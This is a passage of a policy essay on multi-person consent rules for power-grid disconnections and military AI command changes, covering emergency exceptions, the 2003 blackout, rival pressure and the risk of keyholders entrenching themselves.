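The rule requires consent for remote commands that together would cut off more than 300 megawatts of demand within ten minutes, or more than 600 within a day, and for changes to relay settings across several substations. Adding the commands together prevents someone from evading the rule by splitting a large disconnection into many small ones.

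Two of three people must approve a request: the shift supervisor in the main control room, a counterpart at the backup control center, and a duty officer at the regional coordinator, a separate organization that oversees several grids. Whoever makes the request cannot approve it. An AI system may draft a request but cannot approve one. The two people outside the main control room use measurements that do not pass through that room's software, and the request shows them which hospitals would lose power and how long restoring it would take.

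The three approvers have five minutes to respond. If each can be reached in that time on 99 percent of occasions, independently of the others, at least two can be reached 99.97 percent of the time. A failure of a shared telephone network could cut off all three, so they need separate lines with their own power.

In an emergency, relays and automatic systems that shed demand keep working without consent. One operator acting alone may also cut off up to 1,500 megawatts if instruments outside the control room show that voltage or frequency has passed an emergency limit. All three approvers receive an alert. The operator's permission ends after 15 minutes unless a second person renews it, and it never covers changes to relay settings, user accounts or the rule itself.

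The 1,500 megawatts figure comes from the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation concluded that by about 3:46 p.m., only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody did this, and the critical line failed about 20 minutes later. The blackout then spread across the region in about seven minutes.

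The operators in 2003 had time to ask for approval, but they did not recognize how serious the situation was. Requiring another person's consent might have made them even more reluctant to act, so the exception has to be generous. It would also let an insider who could falsify the outside instruments cut off an eighth of the imaginary grid. A smaller allowance would reduce the damage from sabotage, but it might leave an honest operator unable to stop a spreading failure.

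The rule would protect only against commands that pass through the device. Power plants and crews who operate breakers by hand would need their own rules. Water and gas companies could use the same approach with different limits. For example, a treatment plant might require two approvals to change the maximum dose of a chemical but let anyone on duty stop the pump.

### Rivals who will not wait

Military officials can object that an enemy without consent rules will act first. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memorandum in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. The Forethought article also takes this problem seriously, since protecting a democracy achieves little if a foreign power then defeats it.

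The objection is strong for decisions about single targets and for defense against a surprise attack. A swarm of drones protecting a ship from missiles cannot wait five minutes for approval. Several people could instead approve that use in advance, for a set area and time, and the drones could then respond as fast as their software allows.

The worry that consent rules would give a rival an advantage is much weaker for changes to the command structure. A rival gains almost nothing if a general needs an hour and two colleagues' consent to change whose orders the drones accept. Such a rule is also worth having even if the rival doesn't adopt one, because it protects a country against its own rogue officers, stolen credentials and faulty AI. This matters if Lin is right that governments cannot check one another's promises about AI. The history of permissive action links is somewhat encouraging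 too, because the generals who first resented them came to value them.

### The emergency exception as the way in

Anyone who wants to escape a consent rule has a reason to declare an emergency. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol did so when he declared martial law. The country's constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly demand an end to martial law, so a second party could end the emergency. But the Assembly could use that power only because its members got into the chamber.

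Removing all exceptions is a poor solution, because crews and operators who cannot do their jobs in a crisis tend to find unofficial, unrecorded ways around the rule.

Emergency exceptions can be narrower than they usually are. In the grid example, outside instruments have to confirm the emergency, and the permission is limited in size and expires unless someone else renews it. Most importantly, the permission does not let the operator change the rule. Someone who falsely declares an emergency can therefore do only limited harm and cannot keep control afterwards. The waiver in Directive 3000.09 is looser. An official whose review it removes can request it, the deputy secretary decides whether the need is urgent, and the directive's critics in Congress learn of it only later.

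A military emergency is harder to measure than a voltage because no instrument can show that an invasion is imminent, and a leader planning a coup will have a plausible reason to claim it is. For an autonomous force, the emergency exception to the consent rule could instead depend on what the force is allowed to do. One commander might be able to activate it alone to shoot down incoming missiles and drones, but never to move it into a city.

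### Locks that entrench their holders

The most fundamental objection is that a consent rule protects whatever arrangement exists when it takes effect. A president about to lose an election could give the keys to loyal allies. If three of five keyholders must approve any change to the list, three allies could refuse for years, and the next government would not control its own weapons. AI makes this worse because human soldiers might eventually desert a group that clung to power, while machines might obey it indefinitely.

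Even when keyholders are honest, people may question their right to withhold consent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a private company should be able to limit what an elected government does with AI. Many people who distrust the government would welcome such a limit, but voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the company's views may change.

The power to block an action is usually less dangerous than the power to order one, except when keyholders can block their own removal. The rule for replacing them therefore has to be different from the rule for using the weapons. Different institutions could appoint keyholders to staggered fixed terms, and their keys could stop working when their terms expire. Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for a government AI project, in which the legislature would have to approve the top officials and could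 protect them from dismissal.

A legislature or a court could also have the power to replace a keyholder without the other keyholders' consent. This makes it harder for keyholders to entrench themselves, but a group that captured the legislature could use the same power to install its own people. If replacement takes several months and two separate votes, the leaders of a sudden coup cannot use it, though a party with a lasting majority still could. A faster procedure would let a new government replace disloyal keyholders sooner, but it would also let it replace honest ones sooner.
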